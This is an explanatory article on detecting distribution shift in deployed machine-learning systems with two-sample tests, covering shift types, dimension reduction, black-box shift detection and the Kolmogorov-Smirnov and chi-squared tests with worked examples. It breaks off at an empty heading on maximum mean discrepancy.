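# Detecting distribution shift in a deployment stream with two-sample tests

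## What a batch-level shift test asks

Distribution shift detection means checking whether the data reaching a deployed machine-learning system still resemble the data its developers tested it on. The distribution of a data source is how often each kind of input turns up, and a *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution behind the developers' data and the one behind the deployment stream. Developers measure a system's error rate on a particular mix of inputs. If the mix changes after release, the error rate can change too, even if the software never crashes or prints a warning.

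Batch-level methods look for distribution shift by comparing a *batch* of recent inputs with a *reference sample* (data from a period when the system worked as intended). They raise an alarm when the two are unlikely to share a distribution. The comparison is a *two-sample test*, which medical statisticians also use to judge whether patients on two treatments recover equally fast.

Suppose a mail-sorting centre runs a classifier (a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories) on images of single handwritten digits. For months the ten digits appear in equal shares, then one day half of the images are sevens. Each seven looks ordinary, so a detector that scores images one at a time for strangeness raises no alarm. But a batch of 100 images, which used to contain about 10 sevens, now contains about 50. If the classifier misreads 10% of sevens and 1% of other digits, its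 overall error rate has risen from 1.9% to 5.5%, even though its accuracy on each digit is unchanged.

This happens in medicine. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, call it a subgroup shift, and give the example of an algorithm validated on people of all ages and then used mostly on the elderly. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, worked with 130,486 retinal photographs and a classifier for diabetic eye disease. The classifier caught between 50% and 79% of the cases needing referral, depending on the patients' ethnic group. The lowest figure comes from only 261 test images and is uncertain, but the figure for white patients, from nearly 3,000 images, was only 54%. A hospital that served mainly one of these groups would send the classifier only familiar kinds of photographs,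 and could still see an error rate quite different from the one in the validation report. Because no single image is atypical in such a case, the three researchers consider outlier detectors unsuitable for it.

### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, an empirical comparison of detection methods, state the problem formally. The reference sample x₁, …, xₙ consists of n draws from a distribution p. The batch x′₁, …, x′ₘ consists of m draws from a distribution q. Nobody knows p or q, only the samples. The *null hypothesis* is that nothing has changed, and the alternative is that something has:

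H₀: p(x) = q(x)  against  H_A: p(x) ≠ q(x)

Two samples from the same distribution always differ a little, so the test has to determine whether the observed difference is larger than chance would readily produce.

Suppose the operators of the sorting centre decided beforehand to watch sevens. For simplicity, assume also that the reference sample is large enough to fix the normal share of sevens at 10%. Today they count six sevens in a batch of 20 images, where they would normally expect two. If nothing has changed, the probability of six or more sevens in a batch of 20 is 0.011. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that the null hypothesis and everything else in the calculation are correct.

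To turn a p-value into an alarm, the operators need a cut-off, and they have to fix it before they look at the data. The cut-off is the *significance level*, the permitted probability that a single test raises an alarm when nothing has changed. An alarm of that sort is a *type I error*, or false alarm. Silence in the face of a real shift is a *type II error*, or miss. The *power* of the test is the probability that it raises an alarm when a given shift has occurred, so power and the probability of a miss add up to one. For the batch of 20, the binomial distribution gives these values:

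| Alarm at | False-alarm probability (sevens still 10%) | Power if sevens are now 50% | Power if sevens are now 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more sevens | 13.3% | 99.9% | 58.9% |
| 5 or more sevens | 4.3% | 99.4% | 37.0% |
| 6 or more sevens | 1.1% | 97.9% | 19.6% |

Someone who wants a significance level of 5% would pick the middle rule. At a fixed batch size, a stricter rule reduces false alarms only by missing more shifts. The last two columns also show that a test's power depends on the shift. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) accordingly defines power relative to a stated class of alternatives. The middle rule misses a doubling of the share of sevens in 63% of batches. The absence of an alarm is thus weak evidence that the stream is unchanged, unless the operators know the monitor's power against the shifts they worry about.

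People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put this first in their list of 25 misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. The difference matters for a monitor. Suppose that 10 batches in every 1,000 come from a day with half sevens. The middle rule catches practically all 10 and raises about 43 false alarms among the other 990. About four in five alarms are then false, even though the significance level is below 5%.

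Greenland and colleagues also stress that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions, not against the null hypothesis in particular. The calculation for the sorting centre assumes that the images are independent. If all 20 images came from one company's mailing to a district whose code contains many sevens, six sevens would be unremarkable, and the alarm would reflect how the batch was assembled, not a lasting change in the mail.

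### Covariate, label and concept shift

So far only the inputs x have figured. Each input also has a correct answer, or label, y, and a full description of the stream is the joint distribution of the two, which one can split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer for input x, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs whose correct answer is y. Each of the three standard kinds of shift changes one of these factors.

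In a *covariate shift*, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y | x), the relation between inputs and labels, stays the same. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, mention an image classifier trained on natural photographs that then receives drawings. The correct label for a dog is the same in a drawing as in a photograph.

In a *label shift*, the frequencies of the correct answers, p(y), change, but the inputs belonging to each answer look the same. The sevens are an example. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays that marks about 0.1% of patients as positive through the autumn and 5% in January. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

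In a *concept shift*, the relation p(y | x) changes. For example, if the postal service redraws its districts so that mail marked 7 belongs in the southern depot instead of the northern one, the images stay the same but the correct answers change.

The types of shift can overlap. A label shift usually changes p(y | x) too, because the probability of a disease given a symptom depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a finding is 100 times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. A patient with the finding has about a 9% probability of pneumonia if the prevalence is 0.1%, and 84% if it is 5%. A classifier trained on August data will therefore underestimate the probability of pneumonia in January, as Lipton and colleagues suspect theirs does.

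Researchers on data streams tend to call a change in p(x) *virtual drift* and a change in p(y | x) *real drift*. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists "data drift" and "concept drift" as other names for the same pair. Dadalto and colleagues use "virtual drift" differently, for shifts that leave the classifier's performance intact.

### Why inputs alone do not reveal a concept shift

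In deployment the correct answers usually arrive late or never, so most monitors test only the inputs. If a concept shift leaves p(x) unchanged, such a test has no power beyond its false-alarm rate. The test uses only the x values of the reference sample and the batch. When q(x) = p(x), these values have the same distribution whether or not the relation between x and the correct answer has changed, so the probability of an alarm is the same in both cases. A better statistic or a larger batch does not help, and neither does testing the classifier's outputs or confidence, since a fixed classifier computes both from x.

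Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, a preprint that proposes a monitor with access to labels, writes the same point as an identity. Let Z record whether an observation comes from the reference window or the recent one, and let I measure how much the observation reveals about Z. Then

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The left side is the total shift. On the right, the first term is the change in the inputs, and the second is the change in the relation between inputs and answers. A test on inputs estimates only the first term, which can be zero even when the second is large.

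Experiments confirm that tests based only on inputs miss pure concept shift. Oda ran detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 observations with a change halfway. An input-only detector, a classifier trained to tell recent inputs from old ones, raised the alarm 1,000 observations after a pure covariate shift and missed every pure concept shift. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, a single-author preprint mainly about ranking stocks, Sanderink (2026) pooled predicted-error scores over 10,000 small photographs and measured how well they separated shifted from unshifted data by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC was 0.955 when the photographs were corrupted versions of the originals and exactly 0.500 when only their labels changed. Identical photographs must give identical scores, so the second result mainly checks that the experiment matched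 the theory.

In practice the limit is a little less strict, because the relation between inputs and answers often changes at the same time as the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this mixture drift and counts it, along with pure input change, among the shifts that a monitor without labels can detect. However, such an alarm is based on the change in the inputs and doesn't show whether the correct answers have changed. Checking that requires labels, and late labels delay detection. In Oda's tests of the label-using monitor, real drift took 1,300 observations to detect with prompt labels and 2,300 when the labels came 1,000 observations late.

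### When a single input matters more than the batch

In the reverse of the sorting-centre case, the digits arrive in their usual shares, but one of 1,000 images is a photograph of a cat. A batch test will almost certainly miss it, though a detector that scores each image separately should catch it at once. One image can move any share in the batch by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the share of sevens in a batch of 1,000 varies by about one percentage point (one standard deviation) through chance alone. Unaffected inputs dilute a shift, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection for batches in which only a tenth of the inputs are odd. A batch test is the wrong tool when a single odd input matters, such as a corrupted scan that will decide a patient's treatment or an attacker's probe.

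The two approaches are formally similar, and Dadalto and colleagues write both as hypothesis tests. For a single input, they compute a score s(x), which is high when the input suits the model, and reject the input if the score falls below a threshold. For a batch, they score every member and compare all the scores with those of the reference sample. Rabanser and colleagues note that shift detection reduces to anomaly detection when the batch has only one member. A batch of one also has no proportions, so testing it cannot detect the flood of sevens, because a single seven was always a likely input. A batch test can establish that a group of inputs differs from the reference sample, but it does not by itself establish whether any particular member is abnormal.

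Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested both approaches on the same shift. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and then switched to another, on which the accuracy of their smallest network fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six methods that score single photographs separated old from new only modestly, with AUROC values between 0.71 and 0.77, but each took no more than about four milliseconds per photograph. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 photographs generally detected the shift more often as the window grew, and one test detected it consistently even at 16. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the window results count only alarms on shifted windows. An AUROC of 0.73 means that a new photograph scores as more unusual than an old one in 73% of random pairings.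 That difference is too small to classify a single photograph reliably, but large enough to detect across several dozen. The drawback is that a window test gives no result until the window is full.

### From reference sample to response

To set up a batch-level monitor, operators first set aside a reference sample from a period when the system worked. They then choose a *representation*, a short list of numbers that stands in for each input, because raw images and texts have too many dimensions for most tests to compare them well. A two-sample test uses these representations to compute one or a few statistics that measure how far apart the reference sample and the batch are. The significance level sets a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when a statistic exceeds it.

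A person or another program then has to respond. For medical devices, Koch and colleagues describe a manufacturer that periodically tests incoming images against its validation data. If the test raises an alarm, the manufacturer investigates the cause, such as new patient groups or new cameras, and the consequences for patients. It takes corrective action only if the investigation shows a need, since a real shift can be harmless.

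## Reducing the data before the test

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. A distribution shift may change just a few of them, and ordinary variation in the rest makes that change harder to detect when a test compares all 3,072. Most monitors therefore test a representation with fewer numbers. The test cannot detect a shift that does not change this representation.

### Why tests on raw data are weak

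Many general-purpose tests use the distances between pairs of inputs. If the stream has shifted, inputs from the batch should on average lie further from the reference inputs than the reference inputs lie from each other. Suppose each input consists of d independent measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and a shift raises the mean of the first measurement by 1. The squared distance between two inputs then averages 2d within one distribution and 2d + 1 across the two. These averages are 2 and 3 for a single measurement, but 1,568 and 1,569 for 784 measurements, the number of pixels in a standard image of a handwritten digit. With 784 measurements, the squared distance between two random inputs has a standard deviation of about 79, so detecting the difference of 1 takes far more data.

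Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, worked this out for the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions computed from pairwise similarities of their samples. Its similarity function, the kernel, has a scale that sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar, and a common choice is the median distance between inputs. With a Gaussian kernel at that scale, and two distributions whose means differ by μ₁ − μ₂ and whose measurements all have standard deviation σ,

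MMD² ≈ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (σ²(d + 2)e), with e ≈ 2.718

The squared MMD shrinks roughly as 1/d even though the means stay equally far apart. In simulations, the power of the test fell with dimension at every scale the researchers tried. People had believed otherwise partly because of a theorem that the error in estimating MMD doesn't grow with dimension. The theorem is correct, but it is little help when the MMD itself approaches zero.

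The result holds for what Reddi and colleagues call fair alternatives, which are shifts whose Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how distinguishable two fully known distributions are) stays constant as dimensions are added. A change in the mean or variance of one measurement is a fair alternative. If every measurement shifts by 1, the divergence grows in proportion to d, the problem becomes artificially easier, and power falls only slowly. The warning therefore applies more to a fault in one sensor out of hundreds than to a new camera that darkens every pixel. Lipton and colleagues cite this work for the claim that two-sample tests in high dimensions are "exponentially harder", but it demonstrates a polynomial decline in power, and Reddi and colleagues describe it as a first step that does not settle the question.

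Replacing the kernel test with another general test may not help. In a follow-up paper, *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) proved that when two distributions differ only in their means, Gaussian MMD has the same power in high dimensions as tests designed for that case. If the measurements are also uncorrelated and equally variable, no test does better for large samples. Knowing which measurements to test does help, because a test on the first measurement alone has the same power whether the input has one measurement or 784.

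Images may be easier to test than their pixel count suggests. For example, photographs of one object on a turntable vary only with the angle, whatever their resolution. Cheng and Xie (2021) proved in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* that for data on or near such a low-dimensional surface, the power of a kernel test depends on the dimension of the surface rather than the number of pixels, provided that the noise in each pixel is small enough. Their experiments with images of increasing resolution were consistent with this result. But the required sample size still grows with the dimension of the surface, and street scenes or X-rays vary in many more ways than photographs of an object on a turntable do.

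Testing each raw column separately avoids the distance problem but misses changes that affect only the relationship between columns. Suppose two sensors each read "high" half of the time and always agree, but after a fault they always disagree. Each sensor still reads "high" half of the time, so no test on a single column can detect the fault. Some columns can also cause false alarms. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) injected artificial shifts into a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of the online retailer Trendyol. Their column-by-column test raised an alarm whether or not there was a shift, because some columns resembled identification numbers and differed between the two samples only as a result of how the samples were drawn. Raw text is harder to compare column by column, since messages of different lengths have different numbers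 of raw values.

### Summaries of the raw input

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the reference data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It represents each input by its positions along the first K directions. Rabanser and colleagues used 32 directions, which retained about 80% of the variance of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

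However, the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the most sensitive to shift. For example, suppose two thermometers measure the temperature of a room, which varies with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and each adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The first principal component is essentially the average of the two readings, and the second is their difference. If one thermometer starts to read half a degree too high, the average moves by 0.05 standard deviations and the difference by 3.5. A monitor that keeps only the first component will probably miss the fault. *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019) reports that, averaged over the kinds of change it considers, the component with the least variance is the most sensitive, mainly because of changes that affect only one variable or parameter.

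Keeping the minor components instead is not reliable either. *Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity* (2022) simulated 20 variables whose correlations switched between several normal states. When the detector used only the average of three states, the minor components still gave some sign of a change, but with seven states they gave none.

A *sparse random projection* multiplies the D raw numbers by a random matrix that consists mostly of zeros. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues used, each entry of the matrix is

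+√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v), 0 with probability 1 − 1/v, −√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v)

where K is the number of outputs and v = √D. (The paper prints v = 1/√D, which would give probabilities above 1.) For a CIFAR-10 photograph, each of the 32 outputs adds and subtracts about 55 randomly chosen values out of 3,072. The projection needs no training data and roughly preserves the distances between inputs. On the other hand, a given value has a 56% probability of entering none of the 32 outputs, so a fault in one pixel is more likely than not to be lost completely. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (2011) combined a random projection with a classical test for a difference in means. It beat several competitors in simulations with 200 variables and samples of about 100, when the variables were correlated or a few of them carried most of the variance.

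An *autoencoder* is a pair of neural networks. The encoder φ compresses an input to a few numbers, and the decoder ψ approximately reconstructs the input from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖². The monitor then discards the decoder and tests the encoder's output. Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can capture curved patterns, but training on squared error favours large areas of an image over fine detail. An *untrained autoencoder* keeps the encoder's initial random weights, so it is like a random projection, but non-linear. Its structure still combines neighbouring pixels.

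### Summaries from a trained model

A deployed classifier already reduces every input to a few numbers. Its *soft outputs* are the probabilities it assigns to the categories, such as the ten digits in handwritten digit recognition. Its *hard prediction* is the category with the highest probability. If blurring lowers the probability of "seven" from 0.99 to 0.70 on a typical image of a seven, the soft outputs change but the hard prediction is still "seven". In Rabanser and colleagues' benchmark, soft outputs were the best reduction overall for detecting shift. They require no extra computation, and they discard information that the classifier has learned not to use.

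An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a neural network computes in one of its later layers. It usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers and preserves much more of the input than the final output does. Almansour and Tonguz ran their window tests on aerial photographs with embeddings taken just before the classification layer. Embeddings can also come from a network other than the deployed one. For text, a pretrained language model can convert inputs of different lengths into lists of the same length. Operators often shorten embeddings further. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) applies PCA to windows of 200 embeddings before analysing their geometric shape, because distances between the full embeddings are too similar to be informative. The paper adds that its detection results do not themselves justify using PCA.

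What an embedding preserves depends on how its network was trained. Training a network to recognise pneumonia does not require it to encode which scanner took the X-ray. A *self-supervised* network learns without labels, for instance by matching two altered copies of the same image, which requires it to encode more general features. A *domain classifier* learns to distinguish the reference sample from the batch and produces its own one-number summary, but the operators have to train a new one for every batch.

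For an agent that chooses actions, the test can also use the agent's value estimate, which is the total future reward it expects from the current situation. This test will miss a shift that leaves the estimate unchanged, even if the estimate is now wrong. Another option is the probabilities the agent assigns to its possible actions, which correspond to a classifier's soft outputs and presumably have the same strengths and weaknesses. The evidence on soft outputs and embeddings in this section comes from classifiers, so it applies to agents only by analogy. In a related field, *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) proposes two-sample tests for comparing the conditions in road tests of self-driving vehicles. One of its experiments checks the tests' sensitivity on artificial one-dimensional data with 20,000 points per distribution, which is much simpler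 than data from real traffic.

Some agents also predict the next state of their surroundings. The prediction alone is a function of what the agent has already observed, but one step later the agent observes the actual state, which serves as a correct answer to compare with the prediction. Suppose a warehouse robot drives onto a wet floor that looks dry. Its camera images have the usual distribution, but each command moves it less far than predicted. A test on the prediction errors could detect this change in the relation between action and result, while a test on the images would miss it.

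### Black-box shift detection

*Black-box shift detection* (BBSD) tests the outputs of the deployed classifier instead of its inputs. For label shift, Lipton and colleagues proved that under mild conditions the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the distribution of correct answers does.

Write f for the classifier and ŷ = f(x) for its prediction. As before, y is the correct answer, p describes the reference data and q the deployment stream. Under label shift, q(x | y) = p(x | y). Because the classifier sees only x and doesn't change, it treats the inputs of each class as it did before:

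q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y)

The overall frequency of each prediction is the sum of its frequencies within the true classes, weighted by how common those classes are:

q(ŷ) = Σ_y q(ŷ | y) q(y) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y)

Now collect the values p(ŷ = i | y = j) in a matrix C, with one row per prediction and one column per true class. This is the classifier's *confusion matrix*, which its developers can estimate from labelled reference data. If q_y and q_ŷ stand for the lists of class and prediction frequencies in the stream, the equation becomes q_ŷ = C q_y. The same holds for the reference data, p_ŷ = C p_y, and subtracting gives

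q_ŷ − p_ŷ = C (q_y − p_y)

If the class frequencies are unchanged, the right side is zero, so the prediction frequencies are unchanged too. For unchanged prediction frequencies to imply unchanged class frequencies, C must be invertible, which means that multiplying C by a nonzero list of changes never gives zero. Lipton and colleagues also assume that every class in the stream occurs in the reference data, because estimating a class's column of C requires reference examples of that class.

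For a two-class example, suppose the mail-sorting centre only wants to separate sevens from other digits, and its classifier has this confusion matrix:

| Prediction | Image is a seven | Image is another digit |
|---|---|---|
| "Seven" | 90% | 1% |
| "Other" | 10% | 99% |

When 10% of the images are sevens, the classifier outputs "seven" for 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 9.9% of them. When the share of sevens rises to 50%, it outputs "seven" for 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 45.5%. The operators can also calculate the true share from the classifier's outputs, without labelling any new images. If s is the unknown share of sevens, then 0.90s + 0.01(1 − s) = 0.455, so s = (0.455 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 50%.

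With two classes, the change in the share of "seven" predictions is always the change in the true share multiplied by the difference between the two entries in the top row of the matrix, here 0.89. Even a classifier that is nearly always wrong would work as well as an accurate one, because the difference would be large and negative. But if the classifier outputs "seven" for 30% of sevens and 30% of other digits, the difference is zero and the matrix is *singular* (not invertible). The share of "seven" predictions then stays at 30% however the share of sevens in the mail changes.

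With more than two classes, a singular confusion matrix can hide some label shifts but not others. Suppose a classifier cannot tell ones from sevens and calls half of each group "one" and the other half "seven". The distribution of its predictions stays the same if sevens replace ones in the mail, but changes if fours replace ones.

A confusion matrix can also be singular because the classifier never predicts a rare class. For example, a pneumonia classifier might give patients with pneumonia an average probability of 30% and other patients 2%, and never exceed 50%. Its hard prediction is then always "healthy", but its average predicted probability still rises from 2.0% to 3.4% if the prevalence of pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%. Lipton and colleagues recommend using these soft outputs in such cases, or merging the classes that the classifier confuses, although the test then can't detect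 shifts between the merged classes.

A nearly singular matrix is also a problem. If the top row were 55% and 45%, a rise of 40 percentage points in the share of sevens would raise the share of "seven" predictions by only 4 points. The researchers suggest judging a classifier by the smallest singular value of its confusion matrix, which is the factor by which the matrix scales the change it shrinks most. Operators can estimate this value before deployment. In an experiment, Lipton and colleagues removed some of the fives from a set of handwritten digits and tested the predictions of a small neural network. The test had much higher power when the network had made five passes through the training data than when it had made one, and the network's smallest singular value was larger. With half of the fives removed, the test was more powerful than a kernel test on the raw images and nearly as powerful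 as a test on the true labels.

If the shift is not a label shift, only part of the theorem holds. A change in the distribution of predictions still proves that the inputs have changed, since the classifier is fixed, but it no longer proves that the class frequencies have changed. Suppose the share of sevens stays at 10%, but a new scanner leaves marks that make the classifier misclassify 11% of the other digits as sevens instead of 1%. The share of "seven" predictions rises from 9.9% to 18.9%. Operators who assumed a label shift would calculate that the share of sevens had doubled to about 20%.

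Two changes can also cancel each other out. If the share of sevens falls to 5% while the scanner raises the false "seven" rate to 5.7%, the share of "seven" predictions stays at 9.9%, so a test on hard predictions flags the shift only at its false-alarm rate.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a check for this confusion. After a test raises an alarm, the program estimates the new disease frequency from the classifier's outputs and resamples the reference data to match it. It then compares the embeddings of the resampled reference images with those of the batch. If they no longer differ, the program attributes the alarm to disease frequency. If they still differ, the images have changed, and the program tests the classifier's outputs to check whether disease frequency has changed too.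 With 1,000 images per batch, the program correctly identified pure changes in disease frequency 95% of the time and mixed shifts 85% of the time.

### Shifts that disappear in the reduction

Every representation described so far maps many different inputs to the same short list of numbers, so a test on those numbers cannot detect a shift that only replaces inputs with others that have the same representation. Suppose a monitor divides each image into blocks of two by two pixels and records the average brightness of each block. A fault in the scanner then makes every odd row of pixels ten units brighter and every even row ten units darker. Each block contains two pixels of each kind, so its average stays the same, provided no pixel was already close to black or white. Every image now has stripes that might well confuse the classifier, but no test on the block averages can detect the fault,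 however large the batch.

The same construction works for any linear reduction. When PCA keeps 32 of 3,072 dimensions, adding a pattern from the other 3,040 to every image does not change the representation.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is trivial to construct shifts that leave the representation exactly unchanged, but they speculate that such a shift may be "exceedingly unlikely" when no adversary chooses it. They justify their approach by its experimental results and do not offer it as a defence against worst-case attacks. An attacker who knows the representation can look for changes it omits.

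The reply is plausible for exact cancellation, because natural faults rarely affect only the information that a representation discards. But a large natural shift can nearly vanish from the representation, and that can be enough to escape detection. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed the proportion of women in sets of chest X-rays, a test on the outputs of a pneumonia classifier detected fewer than 5% of the shifts. The significance level was 5%, so the test did no better than raising alarms at random. The classifier's outputs carried almost no information about sex, so the shift escaped detection without being designed to.

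### Narrow and broad representations

A broad representation covers more shifts than a narrow one built around the shifts its designers expect, but tests on it usually have less power against each shift. Suppose a shift moves one number in the representation by 0.3 standard deviations, the batch contains 100 inputs, and the reference sample is large enough to fix the old mean. A test on that number alone, at a significance level of 5%, has a power of 85%. If the operators monitor 32 numbers and want to keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5%, one simple method is to test each number at a level of 5%/32, or about 0.16%. The power of the test on the shifted number then drops to 44%. However, if they had monitored only one number and chosen one that had not shifted, the probability of an alarm would have been just 5%.

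Roschewitz and colleagues compared two monitors on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. One tested the soft outputs of the diagnostic classifier. The other reduced embeddings to 32 principal components and tested them with MMD. The output tests were clearly better at detecting changes in disease frequency, where the embedding tests detected fewer than half of the shifts on average. The embedding tests were better at detecting changes in the images. With 250 mammography examinations per batch, the output tests detected only 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners, while the embedding tests detected at least 80%, except when the embeddings came from a network with random weights.

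The choice of network mattered too. Embeddings from the diagnostic classifier and from a network trained with labels on everyday photographs did poorly at detecting changes in the proportion of women. In one set of chest X-rays, both missed a fall from 44% to 25% women, even in large batches. Self-supervised networks detected 85% of such shifts on average with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. One trained only on everyday photographs sometimes outperformed those trained on medical images, so a hospital may not need to train its own.

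These results qualify an earlier finding by Koch and colleagues, also cited by Roschewitz and colleagues, that MMD tests were less accurate than tests on classifier outputs for retinal photographs. The disagreement may come partly from the embeddings, which mattered a great deal in the later study, and partly from the mix of shifts. A ranking of representations holds only for the shifts and networks on which it was measured.

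Operators who don't know which shift to expect can combine a narrow and a broad representation. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses one detector for the classifier's scores and another for its embeddings. Roschewitz and colleagues' combined monitor detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift in batches of 1,000 images. Its false-alarm rate stayed near 5% except on the mammograms, where it was somewhat higher. For a classifier with two categories, adding the embedding test to the two output tests lowers the significance level of each test from 2.5% to about 1.7%. This slightly reduces power to detect changes in disease frequency, which seems reasonable in a hospital that might also buy a new scanner.

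## The two-sample tests and their thresholds

Two-sample tests differ in the statistic they compute and in how they set the threshold for the chosen significance level. Some have a formula for the threshold. Others estimate it by shuffling the data, and the most flexible ones also use part of the data for training.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each dimension

When a representation consists of several continuous numbers, such as a classifier's soft outputs, the simplest approach is to test each number separately. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test* compares cumulative curves. For any value z, let F_ref(z) be the share of reference inputs whose number is at most z, and F_batch(z) the same share for the batch. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

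D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_batch(z)|

Suppose the mail classifier's probability for "seven" is at most 0.5 for 90% of the reference images and for 60% of today's. The gap at 0.5 is then 0.30, so D is at least 0.30.

As Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, points out, the test uses only the ranks of the values. If nothing has changed, every ordering of reference and batch values is equally likely, whatever the underlying distribution, so the same thresholds work for all continuous data. For large samples, the alarm condition at significance level α is approximately

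D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) · √((n + m)/(nm))

where n is the size of the reference sample and m the size of the batch.

Ten independent tests, each at a level of 5%, have a 40% probability of raising at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* keeps this overall probability at or below a chosen level α by running each of the K tests at level α/K. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which here is K · α/K = α. This holds however the tests depend on each other, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction. With α = 5%, the actual false-alarm rate is 4.9% for ten independent tests but only 0.5% for ten identical ones, in which case the monitor is much stricter than it needs to be.

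For ten numbers and an overall level of 0.05, each test runs at 0.005, and the first factor in the formula is 1.73. With 10,000 reference inputs and a batch of 100, the second factor is 0.1005, so the gap must exceed about 0.17. With a batch of 1,000 it must exceed about 0.06. The same calculation for other representations gives:

| Numbers per input | Level of each test | Threshold for a batch of 100 | Threshold for a batch of 1,000 |
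|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.136 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.174 | 0.057 |
| 32 | 0.16% | 0.190 | 0.063 |
| 768 | 0.0065% | 0.228 | 0.075 |

The threshold rises slowly with the number of tests and falls much faster as the batch grows. More reference data would barely lower it here. For ten numbers and a batch of 100, even an infinite reference sample would lower the threshold only from 0.174 to 0.173.

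The formula is rough for small batches. According to *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026), the large-sample approximation can be poor and the exact threshold is hard to compute. For a batch of 10 and a level of 0.5%, the formula gives a threshold of 0.55. An exact calculation that treats the reference curve as known gives about 0.52, and chance alone produces a gap above 0.55 only 0.24% of the time. A monitor that relies on the formula therefore raises only about half the false alarms it is permitted and needlessly loses power. Faster computers have made exact p-values feasible for many more sample sizes. Rounding errors can spoil them, but Viehmann gives a rearranged calculation that avoids this problem.

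The KS test is weak against changes that affect few inputs, however large the changes are. If a fault sends 5% of the values to an extreme, the true cumulative curves differ by at most 0.05, which is below the threshold for testing ten numbers even with a batch of 1,000. A test on the mean would do better, since moving 5% of the values by 20 standard deviations moves the mean by one standard deviation.

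*Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) proves that when the sample sizes n and m differ, as they nearly always do in monitoring, some shifts make the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test less likely to raise an alarm at some significance levels than if nothing had changed. The theorem does not imply that such shifts are common in practice.

### The chi-squared test on predicted classes

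Hard predictions such as "seven" have no natural order, so a cumulative curve makes little sense for them. The *chi-squared test* compares counts. Suppose the sorting centre has 1,000 reference images and a batch of 100, and groups the classifier's predictions into three classes. In this table, the numbers in brackets are the counts one would expect if both samples had the same class frequencies:

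| | "Seven" | "One" | Other digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sample | 100 (109.1) | 100 (100.0) | 800 (790.9) | 1,000 |
| Batch | 20 (10.9) | 10 (10.0) | 70 (79.1) | 100 |

Each expected count E is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total of 1,100. The statistic adds up the squared differences between observed counts O and expected counts, each relative to the expected count:

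X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here X² is 9.48, and the surplus of sevens in the batch contributes 7.58 of that. If nothing has changed, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, where C is the number of classes. With three classes, X² exceeds 5.99 by chance in 5% of batches. The monitor raises an alarm because 9.48 is above this threshold, with a p-value of 0.009.

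The same batch might raise no alarm if the operators counted all ten digits separately. If the 70 other predictions are spread as evenly as possible over the remaining eight digits, X² is 9.6, below the 5% threshold of 16.9 for ten classes. The threshold is this high because it has to allow for random variation in every class, including the eight that show no sign of the shift. Merging classes in advance lowers it.

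The approximation also needs reasonably large expected counts. A common rule of thumb is at least five per cell, but a batch of 20 images has an expected count of only two for each digit.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

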